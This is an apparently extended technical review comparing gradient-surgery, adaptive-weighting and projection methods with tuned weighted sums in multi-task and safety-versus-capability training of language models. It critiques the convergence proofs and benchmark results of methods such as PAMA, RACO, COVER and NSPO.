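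With two objectives, the difference in computing is modest. Xin and colleagues' sweep used nine times as many runs as MGDA, but each step of the weighted sum was about 2.4 times as fast, so the sweep took a little under four times as much computing. It also produced a curve of models, whereas MGDA produced a single model with a tradeoff the experimenter could not choose in advance. MGDA might still be the better choice for a developer who only needs a reasonable compromise and doesn't mind exactly where it lies.

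For larger problems, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, searched for loss weights using population-based training. They trained 12 networks at once with different loss weights. Every five epochs (passes through the data), they gave the worst quarter of the networks the parameters and loss weights of the best quarter, then changed the copied loss weights slightly at random. Over 30 epochs, this method can test up to 30 weightings with roughly the compute of 12 runs. They then trained a new network with the loss weights they had found.

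Royer and colleagues tested this on DomainNet, where a network must sort images in six styles, such as photographs and sketches, into 345 classes. The smaller of their two networks averaged 48.0% accuracy with the searched weights, 46.8% with equal weights, and 42.8% with either PCGrad or CAGrad. With the larger network, the advantage of searched weights over equal ones shrank from 1.2 points to 0.4. On CelebA, a related search reached 91.28%, compared with 91.27% for CAGrad and 91.23% for equal weights. Royer and colleagues say these results are too close to favor any method, and they question whether CelebA is a good enough benchmark.

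They also caution that the surgery methods were not designed for data like DomainNet, where each image belongs to only one style and all the styles share the whole network. But language-model training often has this structure, with separate examples for safety and capability and one network for both.

Royer and colleagues also found that, within a family of networks, the ranking of different weightings changed little with network size, though they tested this only on image networks. A developer could therefore use much less compute on sweeps by searching for weights on a small model and starting from the best ones when training a large model.

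They also found little relation between gradient conflict and final performance. Conflicts often became more common late in training, while the loss kept falling steadily. If conflicts are usually harmless, detecting and removing them at every step wastes compute.

### A comparison from 2025

*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed weights with ten other methods on three datasets. Each score in the table is the average percentage by which the shared network falls short of separate networks trained for each task. Lower is better, and a negative score means the shared network did better.

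| Method | Cityscapes | NYUv2 | NuScenes (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10.62 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Best of 20 fixed weightings | −1.42 | −6.73 | −0.44 |
| MGDA | 22.88 | 0.11 | 5.57 |
| PCGrad | 10.07 | −1.04 | 4.41 |
| FairGrad | 0.65 | −6.35 | 0.67 |
| FAMO | −0.92 | −1.73 | 2.87 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 4.92 | −0.29 | 1.35 |
| AutoScale | −0.03 | −5.67 | −0.37 |

The best fixed weighting has the lowest score on all three datasets. The plain sum does badly on Cityscapes, which supports Xin and colleagues' view that the weights matter there. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) justifies trying other methods on the ground that naive sums are often insufficient. Yang and colleagues' tests support that claim for the plain sum but not for the tuned one.

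The table also gives some support to the one-run argument. FairGrad, which aims to share progress fairly among the tasks, came within 0.4 points of the best fixed weighting on NYUv2. That weighting was the best of 20 results, so some of its lead may be luck, and a gap this small could easily disappear in a repeat. But no surgery method came this close on all three datasets, so a developer with only one run would not know which method to pick. FAMO, for example, which adjusts the weights without separate gradients, did well on Cityscapes but worse than the plain sum on NuScenes.

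AutoScale is a compromise between gradient surgery and fixed weights. During the first fifth of training, it repeatedly searches for weights that make the weighted gradients similar in length and close to perpendicular, as measured by the condition number. It then averages its last ten sets of weights and trains on that fixed weighted sum. On NuScenes, where one run took 156 hours, it came within 0.07 points of the best of 20 weightings. Training with all 20 weightings one after another would have taken 130 days.

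Yang and colleagues developed this procedure after finding that networks trained with good weightings had gradients of similar length. The angles between the gradients did not distinguish good weightings from bad ones, which agrees with Royer and colleagues' finding about conflict. These results suggest that when an adaptive method helps, it may do so by correcting an imbalance in scale, which a fixed set of weights can often correct too.

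### Reinforcement learning

Xin and colleagues tested only supervised learning and left reinforcement learning as an open question. Kurin and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on the Meta-World tasks where PCGrad had first done well. They normalized the rewards so that tasks with large rewards would not dominate, added a penalty on large parameters, and stored more past experience for the network to learn from. With these changes, the plain sum matched PCGrad on ten tasks. On fifty, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kurin and colleagues believe Yu and colleagues' baseline did poorly because it lacked reward normalization.

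A later study, *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), is more favorable to PCGrad. It compared five methods, with ten random seeds each, and PCGrad was among the top two on both ten and fifty tasks. The study ran each method with two versions of the rewards. In the older version, the reward for one task could reach about 1,200 per time step, and scales differed widely between tasks. The newer version keeps every reward between 0 and 10. On fifty tasks, PCGrad's lead was much smaller with the newer rewards, which again suggests it was partly compensating for differences in scale. The study used the settings from each method's original paper, so some baselines may have been under-tuned.

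The comparisons in papers that introduce new methods often don't settle the question. *Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) reports that its method raised CAGrad's success rate by more than 0.10 on ten Meta-World tasks, but this doesn't show that the method beats a tuned weighted sum. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) trains tasks together only if they help each other. On Meta-World, this raised the average success rate by 21% over methods that train on all the tasks jointly.

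In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of simulations at once, again with ten seeds per method. Most of their runs used PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. They also tried GRPO, a critic-free variant introduced for language models. The table gives success rates on the fifty Meta-World tasks.

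| Method | Success rate (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, plain sum | 63.3 | 60.9–65.4 |
| PPO with PCGrad | 59.7 | 55.5–64.1 |
| PPO with CAGrad | 67.7 | 64.8–70.5 |
| PPO with FAMO | 74.5 | 73.3–75.8 |
| PPO, plain sum, separate output layer for each task | 74.0 | 71.5–76.6 |
| GRPO, plain sum | 74.5 | 73.3–75.6 |

CAGrad and FAMO improved on plain PPO, but PCGrad did not. Two simpler changes, giving each task its own output layer and removing the critic, did about as well as FAMO and better than CAGrad. On a second benchmark, where a four-legged robot crosses obstacles, PCGrad, CAGrad and FAMO all scored within about 1.5 points of plain PPO. None of these comparisons included a search over task weights.

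Joshi and colleagues found that gradient conflict arose mainly in the critic, and they saw no similar conflict in the network that chooses the robot's actions. This could explain why removing the critic helped so much. If language models behave the same way, training with GRPO, which has no critic, already avoids most of the conflict that gradient surgery is meant to fix.

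## What do Pareto guarantees add when language models are trained for safety?

On image tasks, most of gradient surgery's early gains disappeared when it was compared with a tuned weighted sum, but safety training for language models might be different. Three recent methods for language models, PAMA, GAPO and RACO, are each proven to converge to Pareto stationarity, but so is ordinary descent on a weighted sum. Unless the new proofs establish something more, the case for these methods rests on their experiments.

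### PAMA learns only from responses that succeed on every objective

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* introduces PAMA, which trains with PPO and a separate reward for each objective. For each sampled response, PAMA estimates one advantage per objective, meaning how much better the response scored than expected, and replaces any negative advantage with zero. It then finds the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the advantages as small as possible, and uses that sum to set the strength of the update.

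PAMA builds on MGDA, which looks for the shortest weighted mixture of the gradients. The length of a mixture is at most the weighted sum of the advantages times a factor that doesn't depend on the weights. PAMA minimizes this upper bound instead of the length itself, so finding the weights takes about as many operations as there are objectives, instead of billions.

Since none of the remaining advantages is negative, the smallest weighted sum is the smallest advantage. A response with advantages of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gets an update of strength 1. If its harmlessness advantage is −2 instead, that advantage becomes 0 and the response has no effect. If PAMA applies this rule to each response separately, it learns only from responses that do better than expected on every objective. It also never directly lowers the probability of a harmful response, which is odd for safety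 training.

Under PAMA's convergence theorem, training approaches a Pareto-stationary point if rewards are bounded, gradients change at a rate of at most κ, and the step size is at most 2/κ. But the proof treats the model's output probability as a single number. Once PAMA has removed the negative advantages, lowering that number improves no objective, so the proof covers a case in which the objectives never conflict.

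With several possible responses, the rule can stop too early. Suppose a model chooses between three:

| Response | Probability | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 3 |
| C | 80% | 1 | 1 |

Both expected rewards are 1.1. Response A exceeds this only on the first reward, B only on the second, and C on neither, so every response gets an update of zero. But moving probability from C to A and B in equal amounts would raise both expected rewards, so the model isn't even Pareto stationary. Averaging the advantages over a batch first would avoid the zero updates in this example, but the rule would then put all its weight on the objective with the smaller average, which could harm the other one.

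Even a sound proof would establish less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a Pareto-stationary point as one where no objective can improve without making another worse, which is the definition of Pareto optimality. The main text correctly calls stationarity a necessary condition for optimality, but a reader who relied on the abstract would think the theorem ruled out dominated models.

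The experiments trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to write long, positive film reviews, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) to give long, funny answers, and LLaMA-2 7B to give long, harmless ones. PAMA did better overall than a fixed weighted sum and a version of MGDA in all three, but the two larger models had only one run per method. The weighted sum was also tested with only one set of weights, and others might have closed the gap. The MGDA version computed its weights from the advantages, as PAMA does, but kept the negative ones. PAMA's lead over it therefore probably comes from discarding negative advantages, and a weighted sum might gain just as much from the same change. Length is also a poor measure of capability, since a long answer can be wrong.

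GAPO, or gradient-adaptive policy optimization, is closer to MGDA. It rescales each objective's gradient and then finds the shortest mixture of the rescaled gradients. Multiplying gradients by positive numbers doesn't change whether some mixture of them cancels, so the rescaling leaves the set of Pareto-stationary points unchanged and affects only which of them training reaches. The Pareto-stationarity guarantee cannot explain GAPO's reported gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness on Mistral-7B, because training on a weighted sum of the objectives has the same guarantee.

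### RACO's theorem is about the weighted sum

RACO has the most careful theory of the three and the most relevant experiments. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt CAGrad to DPO, with one set of preference pairs, and so one DPO loss, for each objective. The user chooses weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. Each step then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients g₁ and g₂ of the two losses, and the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂.
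2. Use CAGrad's rule to find weights p₁ and p₂ for a correction that helps the objective that is improving more slowly.
3. If either p is larger than the user's weight for that objective, lower it to the user's weight.
4. Let u be the direction of the resulting mixture, scaled to length 1, and step against g₀ + c|g₀|u.

The third step, called clipping, is new. In one of the paper's examples, the user gives the first objective a weight of 0.05, but CAGrad gives it 0.69 in the correction. The correction then points partly against g₀, with a cosine of −0.46. Clipping the 0.69 to 0.05 raises the cosine to 0.98.

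The convergence theorem concerns the user's weighted loss, L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂. For c below 1 and a small enough step size η, it gives, over T steps,

(smallest gap)² ≤ (smallest length of the gradient of L)² ≤ 2L₀ / (η(1 − c²)T)

where the gap is again the Pareto stationarity gap and L₀ is the starting value of L. The first inequality is true of any training method. The second inequality does the work, and it shows that training approaches a stationary point of the user's own weighted sum. Pareto stationarity then follows automatically.

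As with CAGrad, the bound is smallest at c = 0, which is plain descent on the weighted sum. Chen and colleagues set c to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 for different models, which makes the bound about 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8 times as large as at c = 0. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect RACO to beat the weighted sum, although a larger bound doesn't mean training is slower in practice.

The proof assumes nothing about how RACO chooses its correction except that u has length at most 1. If RACO chose u at random at every step, the theorem would still hold with the same bound. The guarantee is therefore not evidence that RACO resolves conflicts between objectives well.

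A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, clipped CAGrad has a larger guaranteed fall in L per step than unclipped CAGrad, because clipping turns u toward g₀. By this measure, the best u is the direction of g₀ itself, which would make RACO plain descent on the weighted sum with steps 1 + c times as long. The theorem therefore supports RACO over CAGrad but not over the weighted sum.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not imply global Pareto optimality or show how well the tradeoff on the training pairs carries over to new data. They also note that the theory assumes exact gradients, although the algorithm uses minibatches. A proof for minibatches would have to control how noise affects the clipping.

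RACO could still produce better models. A language model's weighted loss may have many stationary points, and fine-tuning usually ends well before reaching any of them, so the final model depends on the path training takes. The theorem doesn't show whether RACO's path is better.

### A small example with a known frontier

Chen and colleagues illustrate clipping with two prompts and two objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95, that always prefer opposite responses. The example is simple enough to work out the true frontier, which consists of the loss pairs for which e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂) = 1.

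| Method | Weighted loss after 1 step | Weighted loss after 100 steps | First loss after 100 steps | Second loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.42 | 0.20 | 2.87 | 0.06 |
| CAGrad | 0.44 | 0.27 | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| RACO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 2.19 | 0.12 |

RACO is ahead after one step, at least partly because its step is longer. After 100 steps, the plain weighted sum is ahead, and its weighted loss matches the lowest possible value to two decimal places.

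For all three final models, e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂) is within about 0.003 of 1, so the methods reached essentially the same frontier and differ only in where they are on it. A user who preferred RACO's balance could get it from a weighted sum with weights of about 0.11 and 0.89.

### Does RACO do better on real models?

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with plain descent on the weighted sum of the DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights during training. They trained every method, including the weighted sum, with five helpfulness weights from 0.2 to 0.8.

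The safety experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. The dataset was BeaverTails, in which people compared pairs of responses to sensitive prompts, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One scoring model rated the final responses for helpfulness and another rated them for harmlessness. RACO's frontier was better overall than the baselines' on all four language models. On Qwen3-4B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma, RACO was the only method that consistently improved the balance without sacrificing one objective. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than the baselines but much more helpful. Neither was better on both objectives in that case, and a developer who set a high harmlessness weight might prefer a baseline.

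GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's responses with each baseline's, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO's win rate ranged from 53% to 77% across all eight comparisons. With equal weights it ranged from 47% to 71%, and with a helpfulness weight of 0.2 the lowest win rate was 43%.

These win rates are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests that the judge compared 83 pairs of responses and counted a tie as half a win. With so few pairs, chance can move a win rate by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Only about a third of the reported rates are far enough above 50% to rule out chance, and none is far enough below it to show that RACO was worse.

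Individual responses show what a better balance might look like. In one example with a helpfulness weight of 0.8, a user told the Gemma-based models about a plan to break someone's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model called it a great plan. The weighted-sum model advised against it but suggested that the other person might be new to bicycle maintenance. The RACO model told the user not to do it, said it was illegal, and suggested talking to the person instead. These responses were selected to illustrate RACO's advantages, so they don't show how often such differences occur.

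The tuning was also uneven. Chen and colleagues searched for a good value of c for each group of models, and chose 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models. Otherwise they used the default DPO settings of a standard software library, and they describe no comparable search for the weighted sum. A fair comparison would try as many settings for the weighted sum, such as different learning rates or values of DPO's β. This matters because c changes the length of RACO's steps as well as their direction, and Xin and colleagues found in their translation experiments that a method can appear better just because its learning rate was better chosen.

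A second experiment, on summarizing Reddit posts, raises a similar doubt. The objectives were quality and brevity, and RACO had the outermost frontier on both Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B. For each pair of summaries, the score on an objective was σ(a − b), where a is the log probability of the summary preferred on that objective and b is the log probability of the other. In about 60% of the pairs, the higher-quality summary was the longer one, so the two scores were σ(a − b) and σ(b − a), which add up to 1 however the model is trained. To beat another model on both scores, RACO therefore had to gain on the other 40%, where the higher-quality summary was also the shorter one and the objectives did not conflict. Plain descent with a higher learning rate might make the same gain.

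Of the three methods, RACO has the best experimental evidence that gradient surgery helps with safety, because its experiments cover several models and compare whole curves. But they don't separate the benefit of the correction from the benefit of tuning c.

### Nine methods on the same task

An independent comparison is less encouraging for the adaptive methods. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using three rewards:

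- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is right.
- Conciseness is 1 if the response is shorter than the average so far in that training run.
- Clarity is 1 if the response has a marked final answer and visible steps.

They tested nine methods, but not GAPO or RACO. Five combine the rewards into one score: an equally weighted sum, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, PAMA, a Lagrangian method that sets minimum levels for some rewards, and dynamic reward weighting, which adjusts the weights during training using each objective's gradient. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, combine the objectives' losses or gradients.

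On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose early in training and then fell by 10 to 42 percentage points under every method that learned the task. MGDA had the largest fall, but it also ran without the small KL penalty that most of the other methods had. Dynamic reward weighting and the equally weighted sum both ended at 36% accuracy, averaged over three runs. Training on accuracy alone ended at 54%, so most of the fall came from combining the objectives rather than from unstable training.

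On Qwen3-1.7B, only the equally weighted sum had this problem. Its accuracy fell by 20 points as responses shrank to about 210 tokens, while the other methods that learned improved on all three objectives. This is the clearest evidence in the study against the weighted sum. But when Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO, the weighted sum no longer had the problem on Qwen3, although the Qwen2.5 models still had it under nearly every method.

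PAMA failed to learn on either base model, despite its convergence theorem. Its update rule may explain why. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered only 2% of the problems correctly and met the clarity test on 3%. Very few responses could have been better than expected on all three rewards, so PAMA may have had almost nothing to learn from.

Gradient conflict does not explain the drops in accuracy. Lu and Jiang found that the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or positive on three models. PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict, so it would rarely have changed them.

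### How can a rising score lower accuracy?

Lu and Jiang offer a different explanation, based on covariance. Suppose that one training step multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηs), where s is its combined score and η is small, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. They prove that

change in an objective's expected reward ≈ η × covariance of that reward with s

An objective improves if the responses that score well overall also tend to do well on that objective, and gets worse if they tend to do badly on it.

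They illustrate this with a model that can give only two responses. If the model gives the first with probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)(s₁ − s₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards for the objective in question and s₁ and s₂ are their combined scores. Suppose the first response is correct but long and messy, so it gets a reward of 1 for accuracy and 0 for conciseness and clarity. The second is short, neat and wrong, and gets the opposite rewards. With equal weights, the combined scores are 1/3 and 2/3. If the model initially gives each response half the time, the covariance for accuracy is 0.25 × 1 × (−1/3), or about −0.083. One step with η = 1 lowers accuracy from 50% to about 42%, and after ten steps it is 3%.

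The combined score rises throughout, so the optimization is working, but the weights give the short, wrong answer a higher score than the correct one. Giving accuracy a weight above 0.5 reverses the sign of the covariance, and training then moves toward the correct answer without gradient surgery.

The covariance law is less successful at predicting the experimental results. In an instruction-following task, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of training prompts and helpfulness fell slightly, which is consistent with the law. In the mathematics experiment, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang point out that the law describes only a single small step, but a series of small improvements should not add up to a large fall. The cause must be something the law leaves out, such as the size of the real steps, the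 effect of one prompt's update on answers to others, or the difference between training and test problems.

To explain why some models degrade more than others, Lu and Jiang derive a condition under which the gradient of the combined score can be zero only where that score is at its maximum. This would be much stronger than a stationarity guarantee, but it requires the model to already give the best response a high enough probability and to have other properties that are impractical to check in a large model. It also applies to the combined score, which can reach its maximum while accuracy falls.

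### Changing the weights during training

Lu and Jiang use the covariance law to design a method called COVER. COVER keeps a running average of each objective's covariance with the training signal and raises the objective's weight whenever that average is below a target. It never lowers a weight directly, although raising one reduces the others' share. When every average is above its target, COVER trains on an ordinary weighted sum.

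The table shows results on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B for several accuracy targets. A target of zero is the equally weighted sum.

| Accuracy target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Final conciseness | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.863 | 142 |
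| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

The highest target raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but responses became longer and the conciseness score fell. Lu and Jiang say that this is not a Pareto improvement. The covariance normally stayed between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. With those targets, COVER worked much like a fixed schedule that gradually favors accuracy. A weighted sum that gave accuracy a large weight from the start would be the natural comparison.

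They made such a comparison only on the instruction-following task, where the objectives were helpfulness (measured by word count, up to 150 words), following explicit constraints, and conciseness. The table lists the weights in that order.

| Method | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Fixed weights 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
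| Fixed weights 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| Fixed weights 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

The last set of fixed weights nearly matches MGDA on helpfulness and conciseness and follows constraints noticeably better, so a developer who wanted MGDA's balance would probably prefer these weights. The conciseness scores are weak evidence, because each response is scored against earlier responses from the same run, and a score of 0.9 can therefore mean different lengths under different methods.

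Models trained with COVER follow constraints slightly better than models trained with any of the fixed weights. Holding the weights at COVER's averages over training (0.34, 0.35 and 0.31) gives a constraint score of 0.676, compared with 0.714 for COVER. The timing of COVER's weight changes may therefore help, although the fixed weights did better on helpfulness and each result averages only three runs.

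These experiments are much stronger evidence against equal weights than against weighted sums in general. On Qwen3-1.7B, several adaptive methods avoided a failure that occurred with equal weights, which is useful if a developer can do only one run. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adaptive methods mostly failed in the same way as equal weights, and the best remedy that Lu and Jiang found was to give accuracy more weight.

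None of the nine-way comparisons included a safety objective, but Lu and Jiang also trained a model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, using the equally weighted sum and COVER. They measured harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language, not compliance with dangerous requests. The model already scored 0.999 before training, so the score could barely vary and had almost no covariance with anything. COVER therefore raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, until it reached about 70% of the total. The harmlessness score ended at 0.999 under both methods.

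## Does projecting out capability gradients remove the alignment tax?

Most of the methods discussed so far train on several objectives at once, and their guarantees concern where training ends. Projection methods train on safety alone and remove from each update the part that would change capability. They guarantee that any single step, if small enough, leaves capability almost unchanged, which sounds much closer to a promise of no alignment tax. In published tests the tax shrinks on many benchmarks, but the two main projection methods for safety training, NSPO and OGPSA, have been compared only with lightly tuned alternatives.

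### A guarantee about each step

Suppose a training step changes the parameters θ by Δ. If the capability loss C has gradient g, and the matrix H holds its second derivatives (its curvature), a Taylor expansion gives

C(θ + Δ) ≈ C(θ) + g·Δ + ½ Δ·HΔ

The first-order term, g·Δ, is zero if the step is orthogonal to g. To get such a step, a projection method subtracts from the safety gradient s the part that lies along g:

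s − (s·g / |g|²)g

When two gradients conflict, PCGrad also removes from each its component along the other. In the two-gradient example, where the capability gradient is (2, 0), this changes the safety gradient from (−1, 1) to (0, 1), and a small step against the new gradient lowers the safety loss at a rate of 1. Unlike PCGrad, projection methods remove this component even when the gradients agree, and they don't add a projected capability gradient.

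The projected gradient is still a weighted sum of the two gradients. Here it equals s + 0.5g, so capability gets half the weight of safety. If the gradients have a positive dot product, however, the weight on capability is negative, and projection removes a capability improvement that safety training would otherwise have produced.

This happens at the starting point of the two-weight model, a = 0, b = 2, where the safety gradient is (−2, 4) and the capability gradient is (2, 4). The projected safety gradient is (−3.2, 1.6). A step of one tenth its length in the opposite direction lowers the safety loss from 5 to 3.85 but raises the capability loss from 5 to 5.13. A step against the unprojected safety gradient lowers both losses. With very small steps, projection keeps the capability loss at 5 and ends at about a = 1.24, b = 0, with a safety loss of 0.06. This endpoint is not Pareto stationary,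 because decreasing a would still lower both losses.

A model that starts out more capable avoids this problem. If the capability loss starts below 4 and b isn't zero, projection with very small steps reaches the frontier at the point where the capability loss equals its starting value. Full projection therefore fixes the tax at zero in advance. A developer who would give up a little capability for a lot of safety needs to relax the projection.

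### What the Taylor expansion leaves out

The rise from 5 to 5.13 came entirely from the second-order term. This term matters most when capability training has gone well, because g is zero at a minimum of the capability loss. Projection then removes nothing, and the curvature alone determines how much the capability loss rises.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts updates to directions in which the capability loss has little curvature. The paper tests this by writing 3,000 new facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compares the results with those of Adam-NSCL, an older method that projects updates away from the inputs a layer usually receives. Adam-NSCL barely changed the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, which went from 69.5 to 69.2, but the GSM8K mathematics score fell from 73.5 to 39.5. With CrispEdit, the model scored 69.5 on MMLU and 76.0 on GSM8K.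 The experiment involved editing facts rather than safety training, but it shows that a single capability test can miss a large loss elsewhere.

Errors also build up over many steps if the method doesn't recompute the capability gradient g. Suppose that in the two-weight model it computes g only once, at the start, and keeps moving at right angles to it. After it moves a distance d, the capability loss is 5 + d², so the loss rises from 5 to 6 at d = 1 and to 9 at d = 2.

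*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) analyzes the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning on a harmless task erodes safety. It proves that avoiding the alignment-sensitive directions at the start may not be enough, because under certain conditions the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path toward them. Early in training, the distance moved along those directions then grows at least like t², where t is training time, and the damage to safety grows at least like t⁴. The paper concludes that projection is only a "snapshot solution" unless the method keeps updating it.

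The theorem describes training without projection, though. If every step is orthogonal to a fixed set of directions, so is the sum of the steps, and curvature cannot cause movement along those directions. The danger for a projection method is that the sensitive directions change as the model's parameters change. Springer and colleagues' experiments tested other parts of their theory, but not the predicted growth rate.

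The optimizer can also break the guarantee. A projected safety gradient of (2, −1) is orthogonal to a capability gradient of (1, 2). But if the developer passes the projected gradient to Adam, the first step is approximately in the direction (−1, 1), which raises the capability loss.

Finally, g is computed from a limited set of reference data. If those data contain no programming, the guarantee does not protect programming ability. Even for a capability the data do cover, the average loss can stay constant while some answers improve and others get worse.

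### NSPO protects the inputs to each layer

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, which constrains safety updates using the inputs to a network's layers instead of a capability gradient. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Let the columns of K be the inputs that a layer receives while the original model processes general text. An update D with DK = 0 leaves the layer's outputs for those inputs unchanged, because (W + D)K = WK. These updates form the null space of K, and NSPO projects the safety gradient into it.

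In its exact form, this guarantee is stronger than a first-order one because it holds for updates of any size. If every layer's update satisfies DK = 0 and nothing else in the network changes, the first layer's outputs on the reference text stay the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on through to the model's outputs.

However, the exact null space is usually too small to train in. The reference text has far more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, so nearly every direction appears in some token's input. NSPO therefore approximates the null space by computing the eigenvectors of KKᵀ and allowing updates only along those with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the reference inputs lies along its eigenvector.

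Suppose a layer has two inputs and there are two reference tokens, (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01). The eigenvalues are 2 and 0.0002, so NSPO can change only the weight on the second input. Raising that weight by 1 changes the layer's output by 0.01 on the reference tokens, but by 1 on a harmful prompt that produces the input (0, 1). NSPO therefore works only if safety prompts use directions that general text hardly uses.

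### NSPO's results

Niu and colleagues built K from 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks. They then trained with GRPO on 11,000 safety prompts, using a safety classifier's judgments as rewards. The table shows some of their results. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench consist of harmful requests, and the attack success rate is the percentage of these that the model answered harmfully. AlpacaEval compares the model's answers to ordinary instructions with an older model's answers. BFPO trains on preference data with a target that combines helpfulness and safety.

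| Model | HarmBench attack success (%) | SORRY-Bench attack success (%) | MMLU | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 7.50 | 34.15 | 63.79 | 96.15 | 75.44 |
| with BFPO | 4.16 | 29.73 | 63.98 | 97.20 | 78.32 |
| with NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 63.64 | 93.23 | 76.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.83 | 41.88 | 71.71 | 94.35 | 81.65 |
| with BFPO | 11.33 | 34.31 | 71.72 | 95.22 | 83.85 |
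| with NSPO | 0.50 | 19.54 | 71.74 | 94.33 | 81.96 |

On Qwen, NSPO more than halved attack success on SORRY-Bench, and none of the seven capability scores fell by more than 0.04 points. The mathematics reference examples came from GSM8K, which is also one of the tests, but scores on two harder mathematics tests also held up.

Neither NSPO nor BFPO dominates the other on Llama. NSPO was safer on six of the seven safety tests, while BFPO did better on six of the seven capability tests. Some of the capability differences are within the margin of error, but the four-point gap on AlpacaEval is not.

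The other baselines are weaker than they look. Niu and colleagues tested preference mixing with DPO at only one ratio, half safety and half helpfulness preferences. On Llama, this mix lowered GSM8K from 75.44 to 63.76 and raised HarmBench attack success to 15.58%. But both kinds of preference came from the same safety dataset, so the mix included none of the 1,000 mathematics and programming examples that NSPO used to build K. A fairer mix would have included them.

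The closest comparison is with GRPO itself. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but much less capable, and adding the penalty preserved capability but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO, which has no KL penalty, did well on both. However, Niu and colleagues report only one positive KL coefficient, and its value is unclear because the main text gives 0.1 and an appendix table gives 0.001. A smaller positive coefficient or a larger one might have matched NSPO.

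The appendix also lists a β of 0.001 for DPO, where 0.1 is usual. If that value is correct, the DPO models could drift unusually far from the original model, which could explain some of their lost capability.

NSPO has its own settings that trade safety against capability. Niu and colleagues found that lowering the eigenvalue threshold or building K from more examples, up to 2,000, preserved more capability but reduced safety. Raising the threshold did the opposite. With a threshold of zero, the model could hardly change, and with a very high one, NSPO would become GRPO without a KL penalty. Lowering a KL coefficient from a very large value to zero covers the same range. The threshold and the KL coefficient therefore both act like a loss weight, and the remaining question is which preserves more capability at a given level of safety.

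On Llama, NSPO's projection added less time to each training step than the KL penalty it replaced, though it used slightly more memory. A step took 85 seconds with NSPO, compared with 108 for GRPO with the penalty and 81 without it.

### OGPSA removes two directions

OGPSA, or orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment, follows the Taylor argument more directly. Sun and colleagues compute one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful answers. They project the safety gradient to be orthogonal to both, and recompute the two reference gradients every 5 steps for DPO or every 30 steps for SFT. They prove that the projected gradient gives the direction of steepest descent on the safety loss among directions orthogonal to the reference gradients. They also say that this result is local and doesn't guarantee that benchmark scores won't drop.

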